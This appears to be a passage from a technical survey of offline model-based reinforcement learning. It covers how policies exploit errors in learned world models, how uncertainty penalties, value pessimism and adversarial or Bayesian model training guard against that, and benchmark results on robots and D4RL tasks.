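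In *PlayWorld*, Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026) describe both success and exploitation on real robots. They had a robot play with objects on its own, following instructions generated by a vision-language model, to get training data with more failures than human demonstrations contain. They recorded 30 hours of grasps, slips and collisions. Across 18 policies, success rates in the model trained on this data correlated with real success rates at 0.88.

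They then continued training policies inside the model after first training them on only five to ten demonstrations. Real success rates improved by up to 65%. The policies also learned movements that were not in the demonstrations, such as scooping up an object after a poor grasp. The gains were smaller when they repeated the training in a video model built from human demonstrations. Where that model did not detect failures, training became unstable and real success rates fell.

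In PlayWorld, when training continued for too long, policies kept improving in the model while their real success rates declined, though Yin, Mei and colleagues give no figure for the decline. They explain that small errors in depth, contact or the robot's response to commands shift the boundary between success and failure. A grip that barely holds in the video may slip in reality, and extended training moves the policy toward such cases. The effect was strongest when a policy kept returning to the same few high-reward situations.

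In several runs with the weaker video models, policies exploited model errors by learning actions that earned high rewards in the model but made no sense in reality. These policies often still worked well on the robot. Yin, Mei and colleagues suggest that the policies used those actions only in imagined situations that never occur in the real world. If so, strange behavior in rollouts is a reason to test a policy, but it doesn't show that the policy will fail.

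### Warning signs during training

The most direct sign of exploitation is that predicted return rises while real return stays flat or falls. Detecting this requires periodically running saved versions of the policy in the real environment. Changes in the difference between the two returns matter because a constant error does not mislead training. In the dose example, predicted return was too high by 1.25 points at a dose of 0.5, by 5 at the point where training should have stopped, and by 20 at the end.

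A decline is hard to detect with few trials. Yin, Mei and colleagues ran 20 real trials for each saved version. At a success rate near 50%, the difference between two versions then has a standard error of about 16 percentage points, so a 10-point drop could easily go unnoticed.

*When the World Model Lies* (Khassanov, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, illustrates how the choice of measure affects whether the gap between imagined and recorded reward appears to grow. Khassanov tracked DreamerV3, an agent that trains in its own learned model, in a simulated maze where rewards are rare. Between 100,000 and 500,000 steps, the average imagined reward rose from 0.10 to 1.50, while the average reward in the recorded data rose from 0.002 to 0.030. The difference between them grew 15-fold, but their ratio changed little from its initial value of about 50. The recorded data also include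 runs by older versions of the policy, so new runs of the current policy would be a better comparison.

A policy's drift from the data can be a sign that it is exploiting model error, and checking for drift requires no real trials. Janner, Fu and colleagues measured a model's error on a series of policies as training continued. The error grew as the policies moved away from the behavior policy, which had collected the data, though it grew more slowly when the model had more data. An analyst can track drift by estimating how likely the behavior policy would have been to choose the new policy's actions. For the vasopressin rule described earlier, comparing how often the rule and the doctors used the drug would have shown a large departure.

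Checking states and actions together is safer than checking states alone. Yin, Mei and colleagues found that video models trained on human data often turned unfamiliar actions into familiar outcomes, so the generated images can look like the training data even when the robot is doing something new. A policy must drift from the logged behavior to improve on it, and staying close to the data does not establish that a policy is better.

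Predicted rewards outside the logged range are another warning sign, and an analyst can check for them without real trials. A model that predicts a higher reward for one step than any in the log is extrapolating. Some models, such as TrajWorld, cap their reward predictions, so this sign can't appear in their single-step rewards. Predicted totals can be suspicious too, as when the sepsis model's estimates exceeded the benchmark for zero mortality.

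In the fireball experiment, every imagined step earned the ordinary reward of one point, so only the totals looked unusual. The controller trained at the lowest temperature survived for 2,086 imagined steps, about ten times the average for the random play that supplied the training data. But the best controller in the actual game survived for 1,092 steps, about five times that average. A predicted return far above any in the training data can therefore be partly real, and only a trial in the actual environment can show how much.

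## Penalizing model uncertainty

A policy can exploit a model's mistakes because training pays it whatever reward the model predicts. The usual remedy in offline reinforcement learning is to pay less where the model may be wrong. Each imagined step then earns

$$\tilde r(s,a)=\hat r(s,a)-\lambda\,u(s,a)$$

where $u$ measures the model's uncertainty and λ sets the price of each unit of it. Two groups published versions of this idea at about the same time in 2020. One subtracts a graded penalty, and the other ends the rollout wherever it can't vouch for the model.

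### From prediction error to a penalty

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, start from the gap between a policy's value in the model and its value in the world. Voloshin and colleagues' formula computes this gap from the states that the policy visits in the world. A mirror-image formula uses the states it visits in the model:

$$\hat V(\pi)-V(\pi)=\gamma\sum_t\gamma^t\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi,\hat P}\big[G(s_t,a_t)\big],\qquad G(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\hat P}V(s')-\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P}V(s')$$

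Here $V(s')$ is the policy's true value from state $s'$, and the rewards are known. The penalty follows in four steps:

1. Rollouts can supply the states and actions in this formula, because the policy visits them in the model. Only $G$ is unknown.
2. $G$ can't be larger than $c\,d(s,a)$, where $d$ is the distance between the predicted and true distributions of the next state, and $c$ reflects how much the true value varies between states. For total variation distance and rewards between 0 and 1, $c$ is 1/(1−γ).
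3. Suppose the analyst has a function $u$ that is at least as large as $d$ for every state and action. Then the model overrates a step by at most $\gamma c\,u(s,a)$.
4. Subtracting this amount from every reward, which means setting λ = γc, gives a value that can't exceed the true one:

$$V(\pi)\ge\sum_t\gamma^t\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi,\hat P}\big[r(s_t,a_t)-\lambda u(s_t,a_t)\big]$$

Training on the penalized reward therefore raises a lower bound on the policy's true value. Let $\epsilon_u(\pi)$ be the discounted sum of $u$ over a policy's rollouts. If training finds the best policy $\hat\pi$ under the penalized reward, then

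$$V(\hat\pi)\ge\max_\pi\big[V(\pi)-2\lambda\,\epsilon_u(\pi)\big]$$

The factor of 2 appears because the model may underestimate π's value by λε_u, and the penalty subtracts the same amount again. In the sepsis example, the doctors' policy is worth 30. If its total penalty is 2, the trained policy must be worth at least 30 − 2 × 2 = 26. A policy worth 45 with a penalty of 5 would raise that minimum to 35. One worth 50 with a penalty of 20 would not raise it, because 50 − 2 × 20 is only 10.

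The guarantee depends on step 3. The function $u$ must be at least as large as the model's error everywhere the policy might go, including places with no data, and this can't be verified from logs. The λ in the theory is also too large to use. For γ = 0.99 it is 99, so a total variation error of 0.01 gives a penalty of 0.99 per step, almost as large as the largest possible reward.

Yu and colleagues therefore treat λ as a setting to tune. They set $u$ to the largest standard deviation that any network in an ensemble outputs, and say this choice has no theoretical guarantee but works well enough. This standard deviation is a network's estimate of noise, whereas many later methods use the disagreement between networks.

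### Ending the rollout at the edge of the data

*MOReL* (Kidambi et al., 2020) divides all state-action pairs into known and unknown. A pair is known only if the analyst can guarantee that the model's total variation error there is at most a threshold α, so the model may be accurate for some unknown pairs too.

In the altered model, an unknown pair leads to an artificial state called HALT, which the policy can never leave and where the reward is −κ at every step. If κ = 1 and γ = 0.99, entering HALT subtracts 99 from the discounted return. Ordinary rewards in this setting lie between −1 and 1, so no rewards the model predicts beyond the boundary can make up for crossing it.

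Kidambi and colleagues show that a policy's value in the altered model can exceed its true value only through errors in the known region and in the distribution of starting states. But their bound on this excess is loose. With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.01, it allows errors in the known region alone to inflate the value by 198 points, on a scale from −100 to 100.

The boundary can also rule out good policies. The bound on the resulting loss is 181 points if the best policy first takes an unknown action at step 10, but only 1.3 points if it first does so at step 500, because discounting leaves little value in the rest of the run.

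In practice, Kidambi and colleagues train four networks and measure the largest distance between any two of their predictions for a state-action pair. The pair counts as unknown when this distance exceeds a tuned threshold.

Yu and colleagues see an advantage in a graded penalty because it lets a policy take a few risky steps and then return to familiar states. Suppose a safe policy earns 1.0 per step, while another takes three steps with an uncertainty of 0.8 each and then earns 1.2 per step. With λ = 1 and γ = 0.99, the penalties total about 2.4 points and the later gain is about 19, so the second policy scores higher under a graded penalty. A boundary at an uncertainty of 0.5 would end its rollout at the first uncertain step. That forgoes the 19 points if the model's predictions for the later steps are right, but prevents a mistake that the graded penalty would allow if they are wrong.

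A boundary is more lenient just inside its threshold, where an uncertainty of 0.49 is not penalized even if the policy incurs it at every step.

### When the penalty works and when it misses

Suppose a policy must choose between two actions. The model predicts a reward of 1.0 for action A, which is correct, and the ensemble's disagreement about A is 0.1. It predicts 1.6 for action B with a disagreement of 0.8, but the true reward for B is 0.4.

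| | A | B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 1.0 | 1.6 | B |
| λ = 0.5 | 0.95 | 1.2 | B |
| λ = 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | A |
| True reward | 1.0 | 0.4 | A |

The choice switches at λ = 0.86. The theory requires the penalty to cover B's error completely, which would take a λ of 1.5. At λ = 1, B's penalized score is still twice its true reward, but the right choice only requires the two actions to be ranked in the right order.

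Now suppose that all the networks make the same mistake about B, so that their disagreement is only 0.05. With λ = 1, B scores 1.55 and A scores 0.9. Raising λ widens B's lead, because A now has the higher disagreement and loses more. No positive λ leads to the right choice, and any threshold that excludes B would exclude A too.

*Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) points out, for engineering simulations, that ensemble disagreement is measured without comparing a new input with the training data, so it can't flag an unfamiliar input if the networks happen to agree. This is more serious in policy training, which optimizes for high predicted reward and low disagreement, because a policy can achieve both where the networks all overestimate the reward by a similar amount.

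### The 2020 benchmark results

Yu and colleagues tested MOPO on 12 D4RL datasets from HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2D, with scores normalized so that a random policy gets about 0 and an expert about 100. MOPO averaged 36.7, compared with 23.5 for MBPO, the method it builds on, which has no penalty. MOPO scored higher than MBPO on 11 of the 12 datasets.

The exception was a Hopper log that mixes expert and mediocre runs, where MOPO scored 23.7 and MBPO scored 56.0. Imitating the actions in that log scored 111.9, so a policy trained in a penalized model could do much worse than imitation when the data is good.

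MOReL averaged 64.4 on the same list of tasks. It beat MOPO on all eight Hopper and Walker2D logs and lost on all four HalfCheetah logs. Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) point out in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that MOReL's scores come from a later version of D4RL with better data, so the comparison favors MOReL. These scores are now mainly of historical interest, since ADM-v2, which also subtracts an uncertainty penalty, averages 87.6.

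Kidambi and colleagues ran a separate test that is more informative about exploitation, training policies with and without MOReL's boundary on data from partly trained robot policies. Without the boundary, real performance on Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2D could decline quickly after a few hundred training steps. With it, real performance rose almost steadily, and the value in the altered model never exceeded the real value by much. These results are far better than one would expect from the bound of 198 points.

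### How closely uncertainty tracks the model's error

Lu, Ball and colleagues compared six uncertainty measures with the model's true error on two kinds of test data. The first came from other logs of the same robot. For the second, they trained policies without a penalty, kept the five whose returns the model overestimated most, and replayed the states and actions from those policies' model rollouts in the simulator to see what would have happened next.

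The table gives rank correlations between uncertainty and error. It omits the square of the pooled standard deviation, which ranked errors almost as well as the standard deviation itself.

| Measure | HalfCheetah, other logs | Hopper, other logs | HalfCheetah, exploiting policies | Hopper, exploiting policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted standard deviation (MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
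| Largest gap between two networks (MOReL) | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Standard deviation of the pooled prediction | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Variance of the networks' log-likelihoods | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| Divergence of one network from the rest | 0.03 | 0.11 | −0.02 | 0.22 |

The simplest measure, the pooled standard deviation, did best. On HalfCheetah, the three good measures all became less reliable for policies that exploit model error, which are the ones a penalty has to detect. A harder test would use policies trained against the penalty, since that training can lead them to exploit errors the penalty misses.

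The three good measures were worse at indicating the size of errors than at ranking them. On the exploiting policies, the Pearson correlation for the pooled standard deviation was 0.52 for HalfCheetah and 0.55 for Hopper.

Lu, Ball and colleagues found no single best ensemble size. Adding networks improved the ranking of errors in some settings and worsened it in others. MOPO's and MOReL's measures tend to grow with the number of networks because each is the largest of several values, so a λ tuned for five networks can be too high for ten. The pooled standard deviation changes much less with ensemble size.

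Their results on rollout length are more surprising. The one-step error came in spikes along a rollout rather than climbing steadily, and the model often recovered afterward. A penalty that detects the spikes therefore makes longer rollouts usable. When they searched for the best settings for each of 12 logs, the search chose rollout lengths from 5 to 47 steps, whereas MOPO had used 1 or 5, and values of λ from 0.21 to 39. These settings gave an average score of 65.2, compared with 34.2 for their own run of MOPO.

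The gain shows how much of the early results depended on tuning, but it overstates what someone with only a log could achieve, because the search compared settings by how well the resulting policies did in the simulator. Tuning also helped less outside locomotion. The tuned method beat CQL, which trains a cautious value function without a dynamics model, on only one of six logs of a simulated hand using a pen or a hammer. On expert pen data, the tuned method scored 50.6, compared with 107.0 for CQL.

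Other researchers broadly agree that disagreement is informative but imperfect. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) states that error outside the data is typically highly correlated with epistemic uncertainty, but that poor uncertainty estimates often make policies worse.

### Tests on physical robots

*Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (Li, Krause and Hutter, 2025) applies the penalty to two walking robots, the four-legged ANYmal D and the humanoid Unitree G1. Its model, RWM-U, processes the last 32 time steps with one recurrent network and passes the result to five prediction heads, whose disagreement is $u$. The policy trains in 100-step rollouts, or two seconds of walking, and never interacts with a robot or simulator during training.

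At λ = 0.2, the policies earned high imagined rewards, but the robots walked unsteadily and often collided with things. At λ = 1.0, the robots walked well, and at λ = 2.0, they stood still or made small, useless movements.

Li, Krause and Hutter then varied the training data for ANYmal D, keeping the total at one million steps, and scored the policies on the real robot:

| Simulated steps | Real steps | Score |
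|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 0.82 |
| 800,000 | 200,000 | 0.91 |
| 600,000 | 400,000 | 0.78 |
| 400,000 | 600,000 | 0.59 |

The policy that collected the data scored 0.79. A policy trained in the usual way, by trial and error in a carefully tuned simulator, scored 0.88. Given the reported spread of 0.03 in its score, the best offline policy clearly outperformed the policy that collected its data and did about as well as the one trained in the simulator.

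Li, Krause and Hutter attribute the decline at the bottom of the table to a lack of variety in the real data, which contain few falls or other failures for the model to learn from. Because the total was fixed, each real step replaced a simulated one, so the test can't show whether the decline came from too much real data or too little simulated data.

These scores don't isolate the effect of the penalty either, but a comparison in simulation does. Without a penalty, the walking policies collided and fell. In a task where a robot arm reaches for a target, the unpenalized policies did reasonably well when the log covered enough situations.

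Zymla and colleagues rebuilt the penalized training in simulation with their own model of ANYmal D. As λ rose, the gap between imagined and simulated return shrank, which agrees with the original finding, but the imagined task reward also fell. A small gap alone therefore doesn't show that λ is right, because a policy that makes the robot stand still is easy to predict but useless.

They also tried the model that Li, Krause and Hutter released. On Zymla and colleagues' data, its forecasts were no better than always predicting the average state.

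### Good ranking, wrong size

Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, examined the released model's uncertainty on the ten 20-second runs published with it. Over forecasts of up to 100 steps, disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.90 with error. Error grows with time anyway, but disagreement ranked errors better than the number of steps since the forecast began.

The disagreement was far too small to be an accurate standard deviation. If it were accurate, about 68% of true values would have been within one standard deviation of the prediction. The actual share was 16% for predictions one step ahead and 4.6% over 100 steps.

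Singh found several causes. The heads share a recurrent network that holds 89% of each member's parameters, so their predictions can't differ about anything that network has missed. The released code also feeds the average prediction back to all five heads at every step, which prevents their differences from building up. When Singh let each head continue from its own predictions, the share within one standard deviation over 100 steps rose from 4.6% to 33%.

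Training separate networks also helped. When each member followed its own predictions on runs that Singh's own models had not seen, the share was 48% for three independent networks and 42% for five heads with a shared base.

Whether this harms policies is unclear. The derivation of the penalty only requires $u$ to cover the error of the next step from the rollout's current state, so the 100-step figure does not directly test that requirement. At one step, the more relevant case, the disagreement would have to be 6.6 times as large to contain 68% of the true values. A larger λ can make up for this factor if it is constant, but not if it differs between states. Singh used one robot, one gait and one small dataset, and trained no policies.

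### Lost improvement where data are thin

A penalty discourages unfamiliar actions, even if they are better than anything in the log. Data quality therefore limits what penalized training can achieve. When Kidambi and colleagues replaced data from a partly trained policy with the same amount of data from random actions, the return of MOReL's policy fell from 3,642 to 2,354 on Hopper and from 3,663 to 1,001 on Ant, a four-legged robot.

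Kidambi and colleagues reply that some of this loss is unavoidable. They construct problems in which the log omits part of what the best policy does, and prove that no method learning only from the log can match that policy. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, omitting 0.2% of the best policy's visits can leave any such method at least 1 point short of the best policy. The proof covers specially built worst cases, so it doesn't show that a particular penalty causes only unavoidable loss.

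A second reply is that the penalty is meant to track model error, not distance from the data. Lu, Ball and colleagues tested how well the pooled standard deviation identifies the 10% of steps with the largest model errors and the 10% farthest from the data. It ranked a high-error step above one of the remaining steps 90% of the time, and a distant step above one of the remaining steps 79% of the time. A policy can therefore leave the data without much penalty where the networks still agree, and in these tests their predictions there were often accurate.

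Yu and colleagues took a log of HalfCheetah learning to run and changed the rewards to favor jumping as well as running. The best run in the log scored 1,809 under the new rewards. MOPO's policy scored 4,017, the unpenalized version 2,971, and the best model-free method 1,070. Here the penalty increased the improvement over the logged data, presumably because it steered training away from jumps that work only in the model.

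The right amount of caution also depends on what happens after training. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies policies that continue to learn from real interaction. The most cautious policy did best when the task stayed the same, but the least cautious did best when the dynamics and rewards changed. The paper proposes training a pool of policies with different levels of caution and choosing among them during use. This requires real trials, so it doesn't help someone who has to commit to one policy in advance.

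### Dependence on λ

The drug-dose example shows what happens when λ is wrong. There, the true value of a dose x is 60 − 10(x − 1)², and the model overrates it by 5x². Suppose the analyst has an uncertainty measure with exactly the right shape, u = x². Training then chooses these doses:

| λ | Chosen dose | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 50.0 |
| 2 | 1.43 | 58.2 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 60.0 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 58.9 |
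| 50 | 0.18 | 53.3 |

In this case, a λ that is off by a factor of two does little harm, and even one that is ten times too large is better than no penalty. The walking robots were much more sensitive to λ, since doubling it from 1.0 to 2.0 made them stand still.

Some methods reduce the tuning that the penalty requires. Lu, Ball and colleagues adjusted λ automatically during training to meet a fixed target, and used the same target and rollout length for all 12 logs. The average score was 49.0, 43% above MOPO with its settings tuned for each task. Choosing the better of two settings for each log raised the average to 57.8. This is good evidence that one rule can work across similar robots, but someone still has to choose the target.

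*UNIQ* (2026) addresses the same problem for learned value functions. The scale of ensemble disagreement differs between tasks, so UNIQ first rescales the disagreement with a statistical calibration method. Singh's results suggest some caution about rescaling, because multipliers fitted to some runs of the robot data came close to the target on average but often failed on individual runs the model had not seen.

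### Confident shared errors

Shared errors are the most serious weakness of disagreement as a penalty, because changing λ can't fix them. Making the networks more independent helped in Singh's tests, but the estimated uncertainty was still too small. *SUMO* (2024) uses the distance from the model's prediction to the nearest recorded examples, instead of disagreement, to measure uncertainty. Substituting this measure raised MOPO's average score from 59.7 to 69.3 and MOReL's from 70.7 to 75.1.

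A search like this can flag an unfamiliar case even if all the networks make similar predictions for it, but it may also penalize cases where the model generalizes correctly.

Neither response helps when the model is wrong about cases that are common in the log. In the earlier drug example, the log omits how ill the patients are, so even independent networks would all predict that the drug lowers survival. A search would also find hundreds of similar patients who received the drug and hundreds who didn't. The penalty would therefore be close to zero for either choice, and the trained policy would withhold the drug.

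## Alternatives to uncertainty penalties

If uncertainty penalties work by guarding against the model's errors, a perfect model should make them unnecessary. Sims, Lu and colleagues tested this in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) by replacing the learned model with the simulator's true dynamics and keeping the rest of the training procedure. An exact model has no uncertainty, so the penalty is zero everywhere and all penalty-based methods become the same procedure. The table compares that procedure with MOBILE, a penalty-based method from 2023. Each robot's scores are averaged over three D4RL logs.

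| Robot | Learned model, with penalty | True dynamics, penalty zero |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 84.8 | 76.4 |
| Hopper | 107.7 | 31.6 |
| Walker2D | 97.6 | 7.6 |

Sims and colleagues call this complete failure, which is accurate for Walker2D but not for HalfCheetah. Still, a better model should not have made any of the robots perform worse.

Ordinary reinforcement learning also trains on the true dynamics, and it works. The remaining difference is rollout length. Ordinary training runs each episode to its end, while these methods stop after a few steps to limit compounding error and use a learned value function to estimate the remaining return. Practitioners won't face this exact situation, because anyone with exact dynamics could run full-length rollouts. But the experiment shows that short rollouts cause a problem even without model error.

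### Values that training never corrects

An agent in a hypothetical corridor, with positions numbered from 0 upward, moves at most one position per step. The log covers positions 0 to 5, and each rollout starts from a logged position and lasts three steps.

1. A rollout that starts at 5 and always moves right gives three training records: 5 to 6, 6 to 7, and 7 to 8.
2. Each record updates the value of the position where it starts, using the value of the position where it ends.
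3. Training therefore sets the value of 7 from the value of 8. But no rollout can reach 8 with a step to spare, so no record ever starts there, and nothing corrects its value.
4. Suppose the network happens to overrate position 8 by 100 points. With γ = 0.99, this adds 99 points to the value of 7, 98 to the value of 6 and 97 to the value of 5.
5. The policy learns to head for 8. Every rollout that gets there stops, so the policy never finds out what 8 is worth.

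Sims and colleagues call position 8 an edge-of-reach state, because some policy can reach it at the last step of a rollout but no policy can reach it earlier. Position 7 can also be the end of a rollout, but rollouts from position 5 reach it one step before the end, so training does update its value.

The error can also compound. A neural network gives similar values to similar states, so raising the value of state 7 tends to raise the value of state 8. If the value of state 8 rises by more than 10.1 points for every 10 points added at state 7, each round of updates starts from higher values than the last, and the values grow without limit.

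When Sims and colleagues trained without a penalty in a model learned from a Walker2D log, the value estimates rose above 10¹⁰. With γ = 0.99, a steady reward is worth 100 times its size, so values that large would be correct only if the model's rewards were near 10⁸ per step. The rewards in the rollouts averaged about 4, the same as under the true dynamics, and they stayed below 10 on the other logs too.

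This argument covers errors in predicted states as well as in predicted rewards, because rewards below 10 can't add up to more than 1,000 whatever states the model predicts. The argument doesn't rule out smaller distortions, though. A model error that inflated a policy's value by 20% would be too small to notice next to an explosion of this size, but it would matter once the explosion was under control.

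A second experiment isolated the cause. The agent moved around a plane with exact dynamics, and training used 10-step rollouts instead of the full 30 steps. The policy improved at first, then began to head for places whose values had never been tested, and eventually ignored the reward and moved toward an arbitrary point at the edge. Supplying the correct values at edge-of-reach states alone fixed the problem, although these were only 0.4% of the states in training.

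Sims and colleagues conclude that existing penalties worked mostly by accident. Model uncertainty tends to be high far from the data, where edge-of-reach states also lie. On three logs, MOPO's penalty correlated at 0.27 to 0.49 with the disagreement among learned value functions, a measure that picks out edge-of-reach states. Such modest correlations suggest that a penalty helps with both model error and edge-of-reach states, but don't show which accounts for most of its benefit.

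### Pessimism about values

Their remedy, Reach-Aware Value Learning (RAVL), trains several value networks, usually ten, and bootstraps from the lowest:

$$Q_n(s,a)\leftarrow r+\gamma\,\min_i Q_i(s',\pi(s'))$$

At position 7, which training updates often, three networks might give values of 49, 50 and 52, so using the lowest, 49, makes little difference. At position 8 they might give 10, 50 and 100, and training would use 10. An extra term in the training objective keeps the networks from becoming too similar.

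EDAC, a 2021 method without a dynamics model, takes the same minimum but trains only on the log. Its networks have no training data for actions that the behavior policy didn't take, so EDAC discourages any departure from the log. In RAVL, the current policy generates the rollouts, so the networks train on that policy's actions, and the minimum mainly lowers the values of states where rollouts end.

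With the true dynamics, RAVL averaged 88 on HalfCheetah, 103 on Hopper and 97 on Walker2D after Sims and colleagues retuned the strength of the extra term. With learned models, it averaged 77.3 over 12 D4RL logs, compared with 80.0 for MOBILE and 76.0 for EDAC. On these robots, value pessimism can therefore replace the penalty with little loss in score.

RAVL doesn't replace the uncertainty penalty everywhere. For tasks with camera images, where the model is harder to learn, Sims and colleagues used both because the penalty improved the results. The value networks can also all overrate the same state, in which case even the lowest estimate is too high.

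### Lowering values without measuring uncertainty

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *COMBO*, also adjust values instead of rewards, but their method needs no estimate of uncertainty. It trains a value function on a mixture of logged and simulated steps, and adds a term that pushes values down on simulated steps and up on logged ones:

$$\min_Q\;\beta\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{model}}[Q(s,a)]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{log}}[Q(s,a)]\Big)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{mix}}\Big[\big(Q(s,a)-r-\gamma Q_{\text{old}}(s',a')\big)^2\Big]$$

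When values are stored in a table, one update with the first term lowers the value of a state-action pair by β($p_{\text{model}}$ − $p_{\text{log}}$)/$p_{\text{mix}}$, where $p_{\text{model}}$, $p_{\text{log}}$ and $p_{\text{mix}}$ are the pair's frequencies in the rollouts, the log and the mixture. With β = 5 and an equal mixture, a pair that makes up 3% of the rollouts and 1% of the log loses 5 points, a pair that is equally common in both is unchanged, and a pair that appears only in the rollouts loses 10. Bootstrapping then passes these changes on to earlier states.

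A large enough β makes the estimate a lower bound on the policy's true value. Unlike MOPO's guarantee, this one doesn't require a function that bounds the model's error at every state and action. But the necessary size of β depends on the model's error, which the analyst doesn't know.

Yu, Kumar and colleagues tested COMBO on logs recorded for one task and relabeled with the rewards of another. In one test, for example, the logs came from a robot arm learning to open a door, and the new task was to close it.

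| New task | Best run in the log | COMBO | MOPO | MOReL | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah jumping (return) | 1,809 | 5,309 | 4,017 | 3,229 | 741 |
| Ant running at an angle (return) | 2,312 | 2,777 | 2,531 | 2,660 | 2,473 |
| Arm closing a door (success rate) | 100% | 98% | 66% | 43% | 37% |

MOPO's uncertainty measure predicted the model's error poorly on the first two tasks, and they suggest this is why the penalty-based methods did worse. In Lu, Ball and colleagues' tests on other tasks, the measure was better at ranking errors than at indicating their size.

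COMBO averages 66.8 on the 12 standard D4RL logs, well behind later methods. It did badly on logs of random behavior, scoring 17.9 on Hopper and 7.0 on Walker2D. That may be because nearly everything a good policy does is rare in such a log, and COMBO lowers the estimated value of rare behavior.

Yu, Kumar and colleagues chose β without real trials, which is a practical advantage. They used the setting that gave simulated steps the lowest values relative to logged ones. This rule guards against overestimation, but it may also favor a needlessly cautious setting.

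Sims and colleagues argue that COMBO overlooks edge-of-reach states too. Their experiment with true dynamics doesn't establish this, because COMBO's adjustment remains even when the model is exact.

### Training the model against the policy

*RAMBO-RL* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2022) makes the model itself pessimistic. Training alternates between improving the policy in the model and changing the model's dynamics so that the policy does worse. The model must stay close to what the log supports, so the goal is the best result in the worst plausible world:

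$$\max_\pi\;\min_{\hat P\in\mathcal P}\;\hat V_{\hat P}(\pi)$$

Here $\mathcal P$ is the set of dynamics that fit the log nearly as well as the best model does.

A worst-case method can choose a different policy than a method that penalizes disagreement between models. Suppose two models fit the log equally well. Drug A is worth 50 points in both, and drug B is worth 60 in one and 90 in the other. B is better in both models, so a worst-case method chooses it. A penalty of two standard deviations would lower B's average from 75 to 45, which is below A's 50, so the penalized method would choose A.

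Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, object that alternating updates are not guaranteed to converge and often make the policy too cautious. In their method, ROMBRL, the policy moves first, and each update anticipates both how the model will respond and how strictly training will constrain the model to fit the logged data. They compared the update rules on one Walker2D log, where alternating updates did worst. Anticipating the model's response helped only a little, but also anticipating the constraint produced most of the gain.

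They then tested trained policies in simulators with added noise, whose standard deviation was 5% of each step's change in state. The scores are averages over nine D4RL logs:

| Method | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| ROMBRL | 92.8 | 93.4 |
| MOBILE | 95.9 | 85.3 |
| CQL | 80.4 | 77.5 |
| COMBO | 89.3 | 72.2 |
| EDAC | 93.0 | 68.3 |
| RAMBO | 82.7 | 66.0 |

Adding noise hardly changed ROMBRL's score, but MOBILE, which scored higher without noise, lost about 11 points. The other methods' noiseless scores come from a public code repository, so differences between training runs could explain part of their decline. RAMBO's large drop shows that training against an adversary doesn't by itself make a policy robust.

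The same happened on a simulated tokamak, a device that confines hot plasma for nuclear fusion. The controllers had to make the plasma follow a target, and their average tracking error was 47 for ROMBRL and 68 for CQL, but 156 for MOBILE and 168 for RAMBO. The test simulator was a set of networks fitted to data from a real device, so these results don't establish how well the controllers would work on that device.

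ROMBRL's guarantee assumes that the true dynamics belong to the set of plausible models, and it weakens when the logged data covers the best policy poorly. If the set is too small, a policy's return under the worst model in the set can still be higher than its real return.

### Preparing for many possible worlds

A policy trained for the worst case may avoid any action whose outcome the logged data doesn't determine. NEUBAY, which Ni, Derman and colleagues present in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, instead fits 100 networks to the data, treats each as a possible world, and maximizes the average return across them. Each rollout uses one network throughout, whereas earlier methods usually pick a new one at every step. The agent also remembers what has happened so far, so it can learn to infer which kind of world it is in and adapt.

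Ni and colleagues illustrate this with two slot machines and 100 plays. The first machine pays out half the time. The log contains no plays of the second, and the networks are about ten times as uncertain about it. With a large enough penalty, the agent always plays the first machine and wins about 50 times. The agent with memory tries the second machine for a while and then settles on the better one. If ten plays were enough to identify the better machine, this agent would win about 90 times when the second machine pays out 90% of the time, and about 46 times when it pays out 10% of the time.

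Without pessimism, something else has to limit the damage from overrated states at the ends of rollouts. NEUBAY makes the rollouts longer, which shrinks the weight of the bootstrapped value (γ^H for a rollout of H steps):

| Steps (γ = 0.99) | Weight of the bootstrapped value | Effect of a 100-point overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.95 | 95 points |
| 64 | 0.53 | 53 points |
| 256 | 0.08 | 8 points |
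| 512 | 0.006 | 0.6 points |

States near the end of a rollout still inherit most of the error, but in a long rollout they are a small share of the training data.

A rollout ends when the networks disagree more than they do anywhere in the logged data. On most tasks with 1,000-step runs, this limit let the longest quarter of rollouts last at least 64 to 512 steps, depending on the task. When Ni and colleagues lowered the limit so that 10% of logged steps exceeded it, the average D4RL score fell from 80.1 to 22.5, and the estimated values were far too high. This result supports the edge-of-reach account with learned models instead of exact ones.

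Long rollouts also need a stable model. NEUBAY's networks use layer normalization, which rescales their internal signals and so limits how far a predicted state can move in one step. In one test without it, predicted states grew out of control after about ten steps. Layer normalization prevents the worst failures, but predictions can still be inaccurate.

Ni and colleagues tested NEUBAY on 33 logs. It set a new best average score on seven, although only three of these gains were statistically significant. How well it did depended on the data:

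| Data | Logs | NEUBAY among the best methods |
|---|---|---|
| Low-quality behavior | 11 | 5 |
| Medium quality, moderate coverage | 7 | 5 |
| Medium quality, narrow coverage | 15 | 3 |

NEUBAY averaged 80.1 on the 12 D4RL locomotion datasets, close to the best competitor's 83.6. On AntMaze, where a four-legged robot has to find its way through a maze and is rewarded only at the goal, NEUBAY averaged 28.8, far behind the best model-based method's 64.9.

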